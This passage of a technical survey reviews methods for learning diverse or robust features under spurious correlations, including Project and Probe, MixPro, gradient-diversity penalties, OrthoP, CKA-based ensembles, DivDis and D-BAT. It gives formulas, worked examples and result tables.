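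Fitting the probe within the same d directions to thousands of balanced target images can also measure bias separately from variance. High accuracy at small d would show that the learned directions contain the robust feature. If accuracy then dropped sharply with only a few labels, the remaining problem would be variance. A comparison with d = 1 and a refitted offset, under the same fixed training settings, would show how much of the accuracy comes from directions after the first.

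### Comparisons with a penalty and with mixed embeddings

Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, tested Project and Probe against their own method, MixPro. MixPro pairs every source embedding with a randomly chosen target embedding of the same class and averages them:

mixed embedding = (1 − s) × source embedding + s × target embedding.

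It then trains one linear classifier on the mixtures. The weight s, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the target counts. The method does not project the embedding, so the classifier can use every direction in it.

In the two-feature example, if target examples are plentiful and the shortcut carries no information in the target, mixing shrinks the shortcut's mean to (1 − s)·y and leaves the robust feature's mean at y. The best shortcut and robust weights for classifying the mixtures are then in the ratio 4(1 − s) : 1. Target accuracy rises from 67.3% at s = 0 to 76.0% at s = 0.5 and 83.7% at s = 0.9. With only a few target examples, a large s makes the classifier depend on the noise in those examples. Xue and colleagues found in both theory and experiments that the best s is smaller when there are fewer target labels.

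They also constructed a case in which Project and Probe fails. The embedding has three coordinates. In the source, each example's label appears in coordinate 1 or 2, chosen at random, and coordinate 3 is noise. In the target, the label appears in coordinate 2 or 3, and coordinate 1 is noise. With squared loss and unlimited source data, the first direction is (1, 1, 0). No direction orthogonal to it is linearly related to the source label, so the loss is lowest when the later directions are zero vectors. A probe on these directions cannot use coordinate 3, so it guesses on the half of target examples whose label is there, which gives about 75% accuracy when the noise is small. MixPro can learn to use coordinate 3 because it trains on target embeddings.

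The failure is an instance of the equal-noise problem, where source labels give no guidance beyond the first direction. The theorem uses the zero vectors as directions, but Chen and colleagues describe their directions as a complete set of unit vectors. Three such vectors would span the whole space, including coordinate 3. Project and Probe would then be an ordinary linear probe, which can solve this task with enough target labels but gains nothing from the source data. The theorem therefore shows that the source data cannot identify coordinate 3, but not that every version of the method loses it.

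Xue and colleagues tested the methods on eight image datasets, with two pretrained networks and 2 to 16 target images per class. Averaged over the datasets, MixPro was the most accurate at every number of labels. It beat the other methods by an average of 4.3% with two images per class and 3.9% with four. Project and Probe did relatively well on balanced targets but worse than the other methods on targets made up only of minority groups. It also did poorly when source and target came from entirely different domains, such as photographs and sketches. This fits Chen and colleagues' own figures, in which Project and Probe's lead over linear probing disappears soonest on mismatched targets.

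A simplified version of MixPro mixes the target embeddings with only the average source embedding of each class, so a two-class task requires storing just two source vectors. It was slightly less accurate than the full method but more accurate than all the others, including Project and Probe. On these datasets, one source mean per class was therefore more useful to the target classifier than a series of learned directions.

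The two papers disagree about whether a strict orthogonality constraint works better than the similarity penalty of Teney and colleagues. For linear classifiers, the penalty applies to the dot products between their weight vectors, so it pushes the vectors apart without requiring exact right angles. Chen and colleagues found that Project and Probe did better on average on three of four datasets, particularly with more target labels, and attributed this to its strict constraint. Xue and colleagues found that, after tuning, the penalty generally did better than the constraint, and they suspect this is because the penalty is more flexible.

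Their explanation is plausible because exact orthogonality can force a classifier to give up predictive information, as it does when the noise is equal in every direction. A penalty discourages overlap but lets a second classifier keep some of that information. The comparison also depends on how each method is run. Xue and colleagues trained 96 classifiers, the largest number Teney and colleagues had used, and fitted a new linear classifier to the outputs of all 96. They also tuned the strength of the penalty. Neither paper separates the effect of strict orthogonality from the effects of these choices, so the evidence does not favour strict orthogonality over a penalty.

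Xue and colleagues also tested tuning without a large validation set. On five datasets, they chose all settings by two-fold cross-validation on the same few target labels used for training. Accuracy fell by less than 10% in most cases compared with tuning on a large validation set, and MixPro remained the best method.

With two classes and two images per class, each fold of cross-validation trains on one image per class and tests on the other two. Over both folds, a setting can get between zero and four images right, so the 54 combinations for Project and Probe have only five possible scores. Many will tie, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Cross-validation is still the fairer test of a few-label method because it uses only labels that the experiment counts.

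Methods that also update the pretrained network did not do better in Xue and colleagues' tests. One such method, which adjusts the network's normalisation layers, reached 72.5% on sketches with one labelled image per class, compared with 75.4% for MixPro. With ten images per class, the two were almost equal, at 79.4% and 79.5%. These results support leaving the embedding frozen when labels are very scarce, provided it contains the features needed for the target.

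### Choosing which examples to label

All of these experiments draw the target labels at random within each class, but choosing which examples to label can make each label more useful. A labeled bird on a mismatched background shows that the shortcut is unreliable, whereas one on a matching background is consistent with both the shortcut and the robust feature. In active learning, the model selects the examples that a person should label, often those it is least certain about. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite earlier evidence that this tends to select examples where the shortcut and the robust feature disagree.

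Finding these examples is not enough if the model then ignores them. Adding 16 new labels to the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds gives them a combined weight of 0.3% in the average loss, and a large network can memorise them without changing how it treats other images. Project and Probe avoids this dilution by fitting its final classifier to target labels only. Chew and Wang avoid it by changing the loss. If L_old is the loss on the existing labels and L_new the loss on the new ones, their basic objective for weights θ is

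L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η·∇L_old(θ)).

The second term measures the loss on the new examples after one training step of size η on the old ones. It favours weights from which further training on the old data also improves predictions for the new examples. The method adds one such term in each round of labelling, and each term's training step uses the whole objective built up so far.

Chew and Wang report that minority-group accuracy rose by up to 29.9% on Waterbirds and 24.0% on CivilComments. These are the largest gains over several ways of selecting examples, so typical gains are smaller. The method also trains the network itself, so its figures can't be compared directly with those for probes on a frozen embedding. It could be combined with Project and Probe, which suggests actively selecting target labels as a next step.

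### When only one class is scarce

Sometimes only one class is hard to label. A company monitoring a language model may have thousands of honest answers but only a handful of confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this case by training probes on language models' internal activations to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. For each set of 1 to 10 positive examples, they compared training with an equal number of negatives to training with all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

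The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007, so the extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce. The methods tested included a full-dimensional linear probe with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty and no learned projection.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also generated artificial spam emails with another language model. Doubling the number of positives with these emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. The probes seemed to pick up the style of the generated text, in effect a new shortcut in the training data.

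The main results use fixed settings and no validation set, because someone with three positive examples cannot spare any for tuning. This makes the protocol a stricter test of learning from few labels than one with a large target validation set. But most of it measures performance on the same distribution as the training examples. The extra negatives no longer helped consistently when the spam probes were applied to text messages instead of emails. With 1 to 10 positives, they raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam detected at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

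## Forcing whole networks to learn different features

Directions in a frozen embedding can only recombine the features it already contains. If the network never learned the robust feature, recovering it requires training a network again and steering it away from the shortcut.

Requiring orthogonal weights is a poor way to make networks with hidden layers learn different features. Suppose one network detects wings in hidden unit 1, and its next layer applies the weights (1, 0) to its two hidden units. A second network can detect wings in hidden unit 2 and apply the weights (0, 1). The weight vectors are orthogonal, but both networks compute the same function. Most of the methods below therefore instead constrain how the output responds to the input, which part of the input a second network receives, or how similar two networks' internal representations are.

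### Penalising aligned input gradients

A network's input gradient lists how fast its score changes with each number in the input. For a linear probe w·z + b, the input gradient is w for every input. For a nonlinear network, it varies between examples, but it doesn't depend on which hidden unit computes which feature.

In a method first posted in May 2021, Teney and colleagues train n classifiers at the same time and minimise

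sum over i of L_i + λ · (sum over pairs i ≠ j and examples k of ∇g_i(h_k)·∇g_j(h_k)),

where L_i is the classification loss of classifier i, h_k is the input for training example k, and g_i is the classifier's highest class score. The first term makes every classifier fit the training labels. The second makes their scores change in different directions around each training example, so their predictions diverge on inputs further away. Since a dot product can be negative, the penalty favours opposed gradients even over orthogonal ones.

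Teney and colleagues first tried training the classifiers one after another, but each new classifier differed only marginally from the last. On the four-block collages, for example, a new classifier would use another pixel of the same handwritten digit. Training the classifiers in parallel worked much better.

The two-feature example suggests one reason. Suppose we fix the angle between two linear probes at 90 degrees. Sequential training gives (4, 1) and then (−1, 4), with a total logistic loss of about 0.51 on source data. The pure features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total loss of about 0.42, so joint training ends up close to them, with the first probe losing a little accuracy and the second gaining more.

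Joint training also helps when the noise is equal in every direction, where the source labels provide no information about a second direction trained after the first. With the shortcut doubled, the best joint pair is (3, −1) and (1, 3). Both are 94.3% accurate on source data. When the shortcut becomes uninformative, their accuracies fall to 37.6% and 82.9%, so target labels could be used to distinguish them.

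On the collages, the classifiers were small networks that worked directly on the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on each test set, where only one block predicts the label:

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 networks, penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 networks, penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
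| 96 networks, penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Each row combines up to four networks, because a network that did well on one block usually did badly on the others. Teney and colleagues picked the best network for each test set by its accuracy on that test set. This selection does not create the gains, because the best of 96 networks guessing at random on 10,240 test images would score only about 51%. However, it does use the test labels to determine which block matters, and the training data don't contain that information.

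A few target labels would not always be enough to identify the best network. The best network for the photographs would classify about 10 of 16 labelled collages correctly on average. If the other 95 networks guessed, three or four of them would get at least 12 right by luck.

The gains were smaller on real images, where the method trained small classifiers on frozen features instead of whole networks. The training photographs in the Biased Activity Recognition dataset show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them elsewhere, such as on ice. The penalty raised the best accuracy among 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%. But spectral decoupling and a penalty on the size of the gradients both reached 67.0%, so diversity may not have been the reason for the gain. The researchers also tuned the strength of every penalty on the test set.

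PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one style held out for testing. Averaged over the four styles, the penalty raised the best classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%. To check that this gain was more than a lucky choice of classifier, Teney and colleagues took the one that did best on paintings and used it to detect horses and people in another photograph collection. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best classifier trained without the penalty. No other penalty they tried gained more than two points on this test.

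### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

Two networks can have orthogonal input gradients and still behave the same on every real image. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and this part is called the data manifold. As with the multiverse loss, the gradients may differ only in directions along which the data do not vary, so networks can satisfy an orthogonality penalty by responding differently to changes that never occur in photographs.

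Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, a follow-up from July of that year, address this with a second penalty. Their loss is

average classification loss + λ1 · average over pairs of cos²(∇f_i, ∇f_j) + λ2 · average of |proj(∇f_i) − ∇f_i|²,

where proj projects a gradient onto the directions in which images vary. The squared cosine is zero only at a right angle, so opposed gradients no longer lower the loss.

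If we add a small amount of Gaussian noise to an input, the two scores change by approximately Gaussian amounts whose correlation is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The mutual information between these changes is −½·log(1 − cos²). When the gradients are orthogonal, it is zero, so the scores respond independently to small random changes around that input. Orthogonality does not make the scores independent across the dataset, because both still have to predict the same label.

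The researchers learned which directions images vary in using principal components or a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. They estimated that the collages vary in about 24 dimensions, so only about 24 gradients can be mutually orthogonal on the manifold. Performance did fall when they trained more than 24 networks.

| Training on the collages | Networks | Average of the best accuracy on each block |
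|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Dot-product penalty from 2021 | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, with masked fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Trained on target data | – | 85.5% |

Without the manifold penalty, many networks relied on one or a few isolated pixels. Networks trained with the penalty responded to whole regions of the image, and four of them were enough to cover all four blocks.

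Masked fine-tuning assigns each pixel to the network with the largest gradient there. For every other network, it replaces that pixel with the value from a random image. The networks then continue training without either penalty. A network assigned to the clothing block therefore trains on informative clothing surrounded by random content, which is almost the same data used to train the upper bound. This explains why the fine-tuned networks come so close to that bound.

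The manifold penalty also brought in new information, because the autoencoder learned from unlabelled test collages as well as training ones. The blocks always change together in the training collages, but they disagree in some of the test collages, which shows that they can vary separately. The 2021 method used no test images in training, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

Teney and colleagues then applied the method to the tissue images in Camelyon17, training linear classifiers on frozen features. For a linear classifier, orthogonal input gradients mean orthogonal weights. In their best version, they projected the weights of 12 classifiers onto 12 principal components, so the classifiers nearly formed a complete orthogonal basis of that space. This version resembles Project and Probe, except that it trains the directions together and chooses one instead of combining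 them all.

With the first of ten pretrained networks, the best classifier's accuracy on data from the new hospital rose from 68.4% to 82.5% after fine-tuning and combining the most accurate classifiers. Across all ten networks, the gain averaged 6.8 points and ranged from 0.9 to 15.1. Final accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%, so the choice of pretrained network mattered more than the penalty.

As before, the researchers chose the best classifier using test labels. To check how well a sample could replace the full test set, they compared accuracy on 1% of the test images (just under 1,000) with accuracy on the rest and found a correlation of 0.9987. A few hundred labels would probably be enough to choose among 12 classifiers, but the smallest few-label experiments allow far fewer.

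### Removing what the first network used

A simpler way to make a second network different is to remove the input directions the first network uses before training the second. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) does this after analysing how many input directions a network uses.

Their theorem, from February 2023, covers inputs whose coordinates are independent given the label. A threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes, with every positive example at γ or above and every negative one at −γ or below, where γ is at least 1. No threshold on any other coordinate separates them, but at least one of those coordinates still determines the label through a nonlinear rule. They consider an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and starting weights that allow it to learn new features. If training converges, under some technical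 conditions, the final score is a positive multiple of

max(0, γ·x1 + 1) − max(0, 1 − γ·x1).

The score depends only on x1, no matter how many other coordinates could classify the data perfectly. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training, where the network reaches the largest possible margin for the size of its weights. It does not cover how quickly a finite network approaches that limit.

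Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 2,048-dimensional embeddings from a frozen ResNet-50. To find the directions it used on Waterbirds, they took the top three singular directions of its first-layer weights. They then combined these three components of one image's embedding with the remaining 2,045 dimensions of another's. The network predicted the first image's label with 91.5% accuracy, almost the same as on unmixed embeddings.

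Their method, OrthoP, projects these directions out of every embedding and trains a second network on what remains. Under the theorem's assumptions, the first network uses only x1 and the second only the other coordinates, so their scores are independent given the label. On real data, the second network was nearly as accurate as the first:

| Dataset | First network | Second network | Correlation of scores within a class |
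|---|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet classes | 93.4% | 91.4% | 0.91 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 79.7% | 71.9% | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 89.9% | 0.94 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.79 |

Two independently trained networks had correlations above 0.99, so the projection made a difference, but a correlation of 0.94 is still far from independence. On Waterbirds, the less accurate network also made about 85% of the more accurate network's mistakes. Removing three directions out of 2,048 seems to leave most of the same information readable from the remaining directions, as in the early rounds of iterative nullspace projection.

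These results do not show whether the second network relied less on the background. The Waterbirds accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so a network could score well by using the background alone.

OrthoP averages the two networks' outputs instead of choosing one network. Morwani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings and found that this average was more robust than an average of two independently trained networks. This could happen even if both networks rely on the same shortcut. Averaging two orthogonal weight vectors of equal length gives a vector 0.71 times as long, which reduces the effect of noise by 29%, but the average keeps any signal that both scores carry. Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a change in the shortcut.

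### Independently trained networks as a control

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can already provide some variety in features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Zhang and Bottou compared one large network with several smaller ones that had a similar total number of parameters and were trained separately on the same data. The two options performed about equally well on the training distribution. But when Zhang and Bottou concatenated the small networks' embeddings and trained a linear probe for a related task, the combined embedding did substantially better than the large network's. They found this for image classifiers and self-supervised networks, and Yang and colleagues found it again in 2025 when both options used equal computation.

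A method that trains several networks to be different needs to beat the same number of independently trained networks, because a group of ordinary networks might also beat a single one.

Networks trained independently can still all learn the same feature. This happens when one feature is easier to learn than the rest, as in some of Shah and colleagues' synthetic data. Joining the networks' embeddings would not then supply the other features.

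### Projecting every layer away from earlier networks

The thesis by Yunis, posted in August 2026, extends the idea of removing used directions from the input to every layer. Training proceeds in rounds, each with a newly initialised network. After a round, Yunis takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix and stores the three input directions with the greatest strengths. If the columns of V are all the directions stored so far for a layer, every gradient G in the next round becomes

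G·(I − V·Vᵀ).

The same projection applies to the weights, because momentum could otherwise move them back toward the stored directions. The layer then cannot respond to anything along those directions. V gains three columns per round, so training becomes impossible, but only after many rounds.

Yunis tested this with a four-layer network on the MNIST-CIFAR images of Shah and colleagues, in which the digit and the photograph each predict the label perfectly. Each round ran for 2,000 passes through the data. To see which half the network used, Yunis replaced one half of each test image with the same half of an image from the other class and kept the original label. A network that relies only on the replaced half gets every image wrong.

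In the first rounds, swapping the digit raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photograph made no difference. In later rounds, the error from swapping the digit fell below 50%, and the error from swapping the photograph rose above 60%. (The thesis gives the last figure as above 70% in one place and as 60% and above in another.) Later networks thus relied more on the photograph than on the digit, even though training used no target data or labels for the shortcut.

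The first-layer weights show how this happened. In round one, the two strongest directions detected the digits 0 and 1 and responded little to the photograph. Later networks used finer and finer curves in the digit. Networks used the photograph only after the method had removed most of the useful patterns in the digit.

The later networks also made more errors on new source images, because the photographs are harder to classify, though training error stayed near zero in every round. Choosing a round by source accuracy would therefore select an early network, which detects the digit. Choosing a network that uses the photograph when it matters still requires some information from the target.

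Yunis ran two controls, and the networks did not learn to use the photographs in either. The first treated each weight matrix as one long vector and made the gradient orthogonal to the flattened singular directions. In a layer with 500 units and 1,000 inputs, this removes one dimension out of 500,000 for each stored direction, so the network can easily get around the constraint. The matrix version removes 500 dimensions because it stops all 500 units from responding to the direction. The second control used Muon, which equalises the strengths within each update. Muon can speed up the learning of a weaker feature, but it doesn't stop the network from using the easy one.

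To check for information inside the networks, Yunis combined the middle-layer representations of five networks and trained a probe on them to tell cars from trucks. The probe was 65.1% accurate for networks from early rounds and 69.3% accurate for those from late rounds. The spread for the late rounds was 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference between early and late rounds, so the swap test is stronger evidence.

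### From orthogonal weights to different representations

Yunis then trained ResNet-18 networks on a larger task, ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and used a linear probe on their representations to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes. This measures how much useful information the representations contain for a new task, not whether a classifier avoids relying on a known shortcut.

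| Networks | Accuracy of the probe on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten trained independently | 29.8% |
| Ten trained with projections | 30.4% |
| Ten trained with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

The first two rows match Zhang and Bottou's finding, although the probe also receives more numbers from ten joined networks than from a single network four times as wide. The projection method did only slightly better than independent training.

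The wing example at the start of the section suggests why. A direction in the first layer refers to fixed pixels, so removing it removes the same pattern from every later network. But a direction in a deeper layer refers to hidden units, and a new network can place the same feature in different units. Yunis found that networks trained with projections had representations about as similar to one another as those of independently trained networks. He concluded that the networks trained with projections were probably relearning the same features in a new arrangement.

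The similarity measure was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of examples, let K be the table of dot products between every pair of centred embeddings from one network, and let M be the same table for another network. Then

CKA = (sum over i, j of K_ij · M_ij) / (|K| · |M|),

where |K| is the root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, meaning that both networks find the same examples similar. Rearranging the coordinates of an embedding leaves its table unchanged, so a network cannot lower CKA by moving a feature to another hidden unit.

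Yunis therefore added CKA itself to the training loss. The first network trains normally. For each later network, the loss on every batch penalizes similarity between its middle layers and those of a randomly chosen earlier network. This raised the probe's accuracy to 35.7%, six percentage points above independent training. Yunis tuned the penalty's strength and the layers it covered, and reported the best setting. Tuning could account for some of the gain, but the repeated runs varied by only about 0.3 points.

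The penalty inherently conflicts with accuracy. If neural collapse is complete in both networks, their tables are essentially the same, whichever features they used. Middle layers can differ more because they have not yet reduced the image to its class.

The thesis's printed formula leaves some doubt about what the penalty measured. Its numerator is |X·Yᵀ|², where the rows of X and Y are the two networks' embeddings, but the definition above corresponds to |Xᵀ·Y|². The printed version is probably a misprint because, unlike that definition, it changes when a network rearranges its coordinates. If the code used it, networks could have lowered the penalty without learning anything new.

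### Language models that change inside but not outside

The gain did not carry over to language modelling. Yunis trained small Transformers, the standard type of language model, on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Here the ensemble averaged the models' predicted probabilities, so the test needed no probe. Six small models did better on Wikipedia than one model three times as wide, but slightly worse on the stories.

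Adding the CKA penalty brought no further improvement. Models trained with the penalty had a cross-entropy of 7.69 on Wikipedia, compared with 7.68 for independently trained models (lower is better). Four variants, including one that pooled the representations of all the words in a passage and one that compared random projections, scored between 7.69 and 7.72.

The representations did become less similar. To see whether the models' behaviour had also changed, Yunis compared the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to the same layers. The penalty had made both the representations and the gradients less similar in the image networks, but in the language models the gradients stayed about as similar as before. The language models had rearranged their internal representations while still making much the same predictions. Yunis suggests that language modelling leaves less spare capacity,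 since no model can predict every next word, so the penalty pushes the network towards superficial changes.

The test may also have been too hard to reveal small gains, since all of these models transferred poorly to Wikipedia. If the cross-entropy uses natural logarithms, a value of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2,200 possible next tokens.

Yunis next tried to make the models' outputs different, since models that make different predictions must compute different functions. One method, negative correlation learning, rewards a model for departing from the average prediction of itself and an earlier model. Other methods give more weight to words that an earlier model predicted badly or was uncertain about. The best scores were 7.65, compared with 7.68 for independent training. The spread was about 0.02 to 0.03, and Yunis does not count the difference as significant. Changing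 how much each model contributed to the average did not help either.

Rewarding a new model for producing different outputs from an earlier model on the training data conflicts with learning from that data. When the earlier model predicts the right word, the new model can differ only by giving that word a different, often worse, probability. When the earlier model is wrong, the ordinary loss already pushes the new model towards a different answer.

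## Requiring disagreement on unlabelled target data

Requiring models to agree on labelled source data and differ only on unlabelled target data largely removes the conflict between learning from the training data and producing different outputs. DivDis and D-BAT, both from 2022, take this approach and were designed for cases where the shortcut and robust features are completely correlated in the source data.

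### Why source data cannot settle the choice

If every waterbird in the source photographs is on water and every landbird is on land, the label could mean either the kind of bird or the kind of background. The source data would be the same in both cases, so a training procedure that uses only those data would produce the same classifier.

If a target photograph shows a duck in a wood, any answer the classifier gives is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its accuracies on such photographs in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so a procedure that scores 95% in one scores 5% in the other. More source data does not change this. Gradient descent still picks a feature, but only because simplicity bias acts as a prior preference. Orthogonal directions can at best supply both candidate features, without showing which one to use.

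The missing information has to come from assumptions about the features, from target labels, or partly from unlabelled target inputs. As an example of using assumptions, *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) reports that a network biased towards shapes helped other models drop a shortcut, because the network's predictions on unlabelled images did not follow the shortcut. This required unlabelled images in which the shortcut failed.

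We can't tell from unlabelled images alone whether the label depends on the bird or the background, because the same photographs could occur in either case. But the images can show that bird and background vary separately, which never happens in the source photographs. One labelled image of a duck in a wood is then enough to tell which of the two the label depends on.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several final layers, called heads. Every head learns to predict the source labels, while a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled target images towards statistical independence. The loss is

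sum over i of L_i + λ1 · (sum over pairs i ≠ j of I_ij) + λ2 · (sum over i of KL(p_i, p)),

where L_i is the source loss of head i and I_ij is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target:

I_ij = sum over classes a, b of p_ij(a, b) · log[ p_ij(a, b) / (p_i(a)·p_j(b)) ].

Here p_ij(a, b) is how often head i predicts a while head j predicts b. If half the target birds have a mismatched background, a bird head and a background head produce each of the four combinations of predictions a quarter of the time, so their mutual information is zero. If both heads follow the background, their mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head follows the background and the other always predicts the opposite, which is useful because the second head would still be using the background.

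A head could also make the mutual information zero by predicting "landbird" for every target image. The last term discourages this by keeping each head's class frequencies p_i close to an expected distribution p, such as that of the source labels.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues removed all minority groups from the source data. They used the original validation images, which still contain those groups, as the unlabelled set, and 16 labelled target examples to choose between two heads. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

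| Label | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Worst-group loss | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open (CelebA) | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive (CelebA) | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair (CelebA) | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup (CelebA) | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
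| Relation between sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks. The exception was wavy hair, where ordinary training already did fairly well, perhaps because hair is easier to learn than cheekbones. Training on the worst group's loss is a weak comparison because the source data contain no minority examples to emphasise. A better control is an ensemble of two ordinary networks, from which Lee and colleagues chose one using target labels. The chosen network reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of DivDis's gain came from making the heads differ.

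DivDis can also find more than two features. On the four-block collages of Teney and colleagues, going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy on photographs stayed close to chance, at 53.4%. Sixteen separate networks with penalised input gradients did slightly worse than DivDis on house numbers and clothing but better on photographs. They were trained without any unlabelled collages in which the blocks disagree.

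### How many labels the choice needs

Choosing between two finished heads takes far fewer labels than fitting a probe. Lee and colleagues derive a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample can stray from the true average. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2·(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random target labels, where Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best head and the next best. For two heads that are 100% and 50% accurate and δ = 0.05, this gives about 35 labels. The dimension of the embedding does not appear in the formula.

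The bound is loose in this case. On a balanced target, a randomly chosen example has a one in two chance of having a mismatched background, and labelling one such example rules out a head that predicts the background perfectly. The probability that four random examples include no mismatch is only 1/16. If all four are mismatched, the choice between heads is still clear, whereas a newly fitted probe could learn the reversed link between background and label.

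DivDis can need even fewer labels if the target image chosen for labelling is the one on which the heads differ most. On MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a digit to a photograph, one label chosen this way was enough to identify the better head, while random selection needed up to 32. On Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than two baselines with 128. One baseline added the labelled examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the final layer. Neither was given the unlabelled target images, so part of DivDis's advantage comes from extra data.

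A single model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which images to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a toy problem in which a model that has learned the shortcut is confident in a large region where it is wrong. Labelling the points it is uncertain about therefore means labelling points it already classifies correctly. This qualifies the earlier evidence, cited by Chew and Wang, that uncertain examples tend to be those where the features disagree. That is plausible for a model that uses both features, because they push its score in opposite directions. But a model that uses only the background is as confident about a duck in a wood as about a sparrow there.

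Someone who knows what the label means may be able to choose a head without target labels. Lee and colleagues used heat maps on source images to show that one MNIST-CIFAR head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. A person could therefore pick the second head from a single image.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first learns from the source labels in the ordinary way. The second minimises its source loss plus α times the average, over unlabelled images, of

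A = −log( p1·(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)·p2 ),

where p1 and p2 are the two networks' probabilities for "waterbird". Suppose the first network gives a probability of 0.99. The penalty is 3.92 if the second also gives 0.99, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 0.02 if it gives 0.01. The second network therefore gains most by confidently contradicting the first.

The motivation is a worst-case argument. If some classifier is optimal on both source and target, the first network's target error is at most its greatest possible disagreement, on the target, with any classifier that fits the source equally well. The second network is trained to find the classifier that disagrees most. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if two features agree on all source data and disagree on all the unlabelled data, and the first network uses only one of them, the second network will use only the other.

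One test of D-BAT used images with a digit above a harder picture. The digit and the picture were completely correlated in the training data, but the digit was random in the test data. Test accuracy rose from 52.9% with ordinary training to 94.8% with D-BAT when the pictures showed clothes, and from 50.0% to 73.3% when they showed vehicles. The D-BAT figures are for the better of two networks, chosen on labelled validation data in which the digit was also random.

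The unlabelled images can come from outside the target. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the target's clothes or vehicles with pictures from other classes, D-BAT still reached 89.0% for clothes but only 58.0% for vehicles. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version with no separate unlabelled set. Under complete correlation, however, the source images contain no examples in which the features disagree.

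D-BAT can fail if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the source images. The second network can then use the shortcut on source images and reverse its predictions on images that resemble the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to one millionth. They found that larger networks needed smaller values, and attribute this partly to those networks' greater capacity to learn this reversal.

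### Independent predictions and orthogonal weights

DivDis and D-BAT compare only predictions, unlike an orthogonality constraint on weights, so rescaling a feature or moving it to another hidden unit doesn't change their penalties.

DivDis also measures independence on target data. On source data, accurate predictors must mostly agree, but on balanced target data a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier are independent. The drawback is that both penalties depend on how often the two features agree in the unlabelled data.

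### When shortcut and label agree too often or too rarely

Let r be the share of unlabelled images on which the shortcut gives the correct label. Suppose the two classes are equally common and one head follows the shortcut exactly. The other head also has to fit the source labels, so the two agree on every image with a matching background. If they disagree on a share q of the mismatched images, they disagree on (1 − r)·q of all images. For heads that predict each class equally often, independence means disagreeing on half of the images, so

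q = 1 / (2·(1 − r)).

At r = 0.5, q is 1, so the other head has to follow the bird on every mismatched image. At r = 0, q is 1/2, so the other head follows the bird on half of the mismatched images and the background on the rest, which gives 75% accuracy on a balanced test set. Above r = 0.5, the formula gives q greater than 1, so the heads can be fully independent only if the other head contradicts the source labels.

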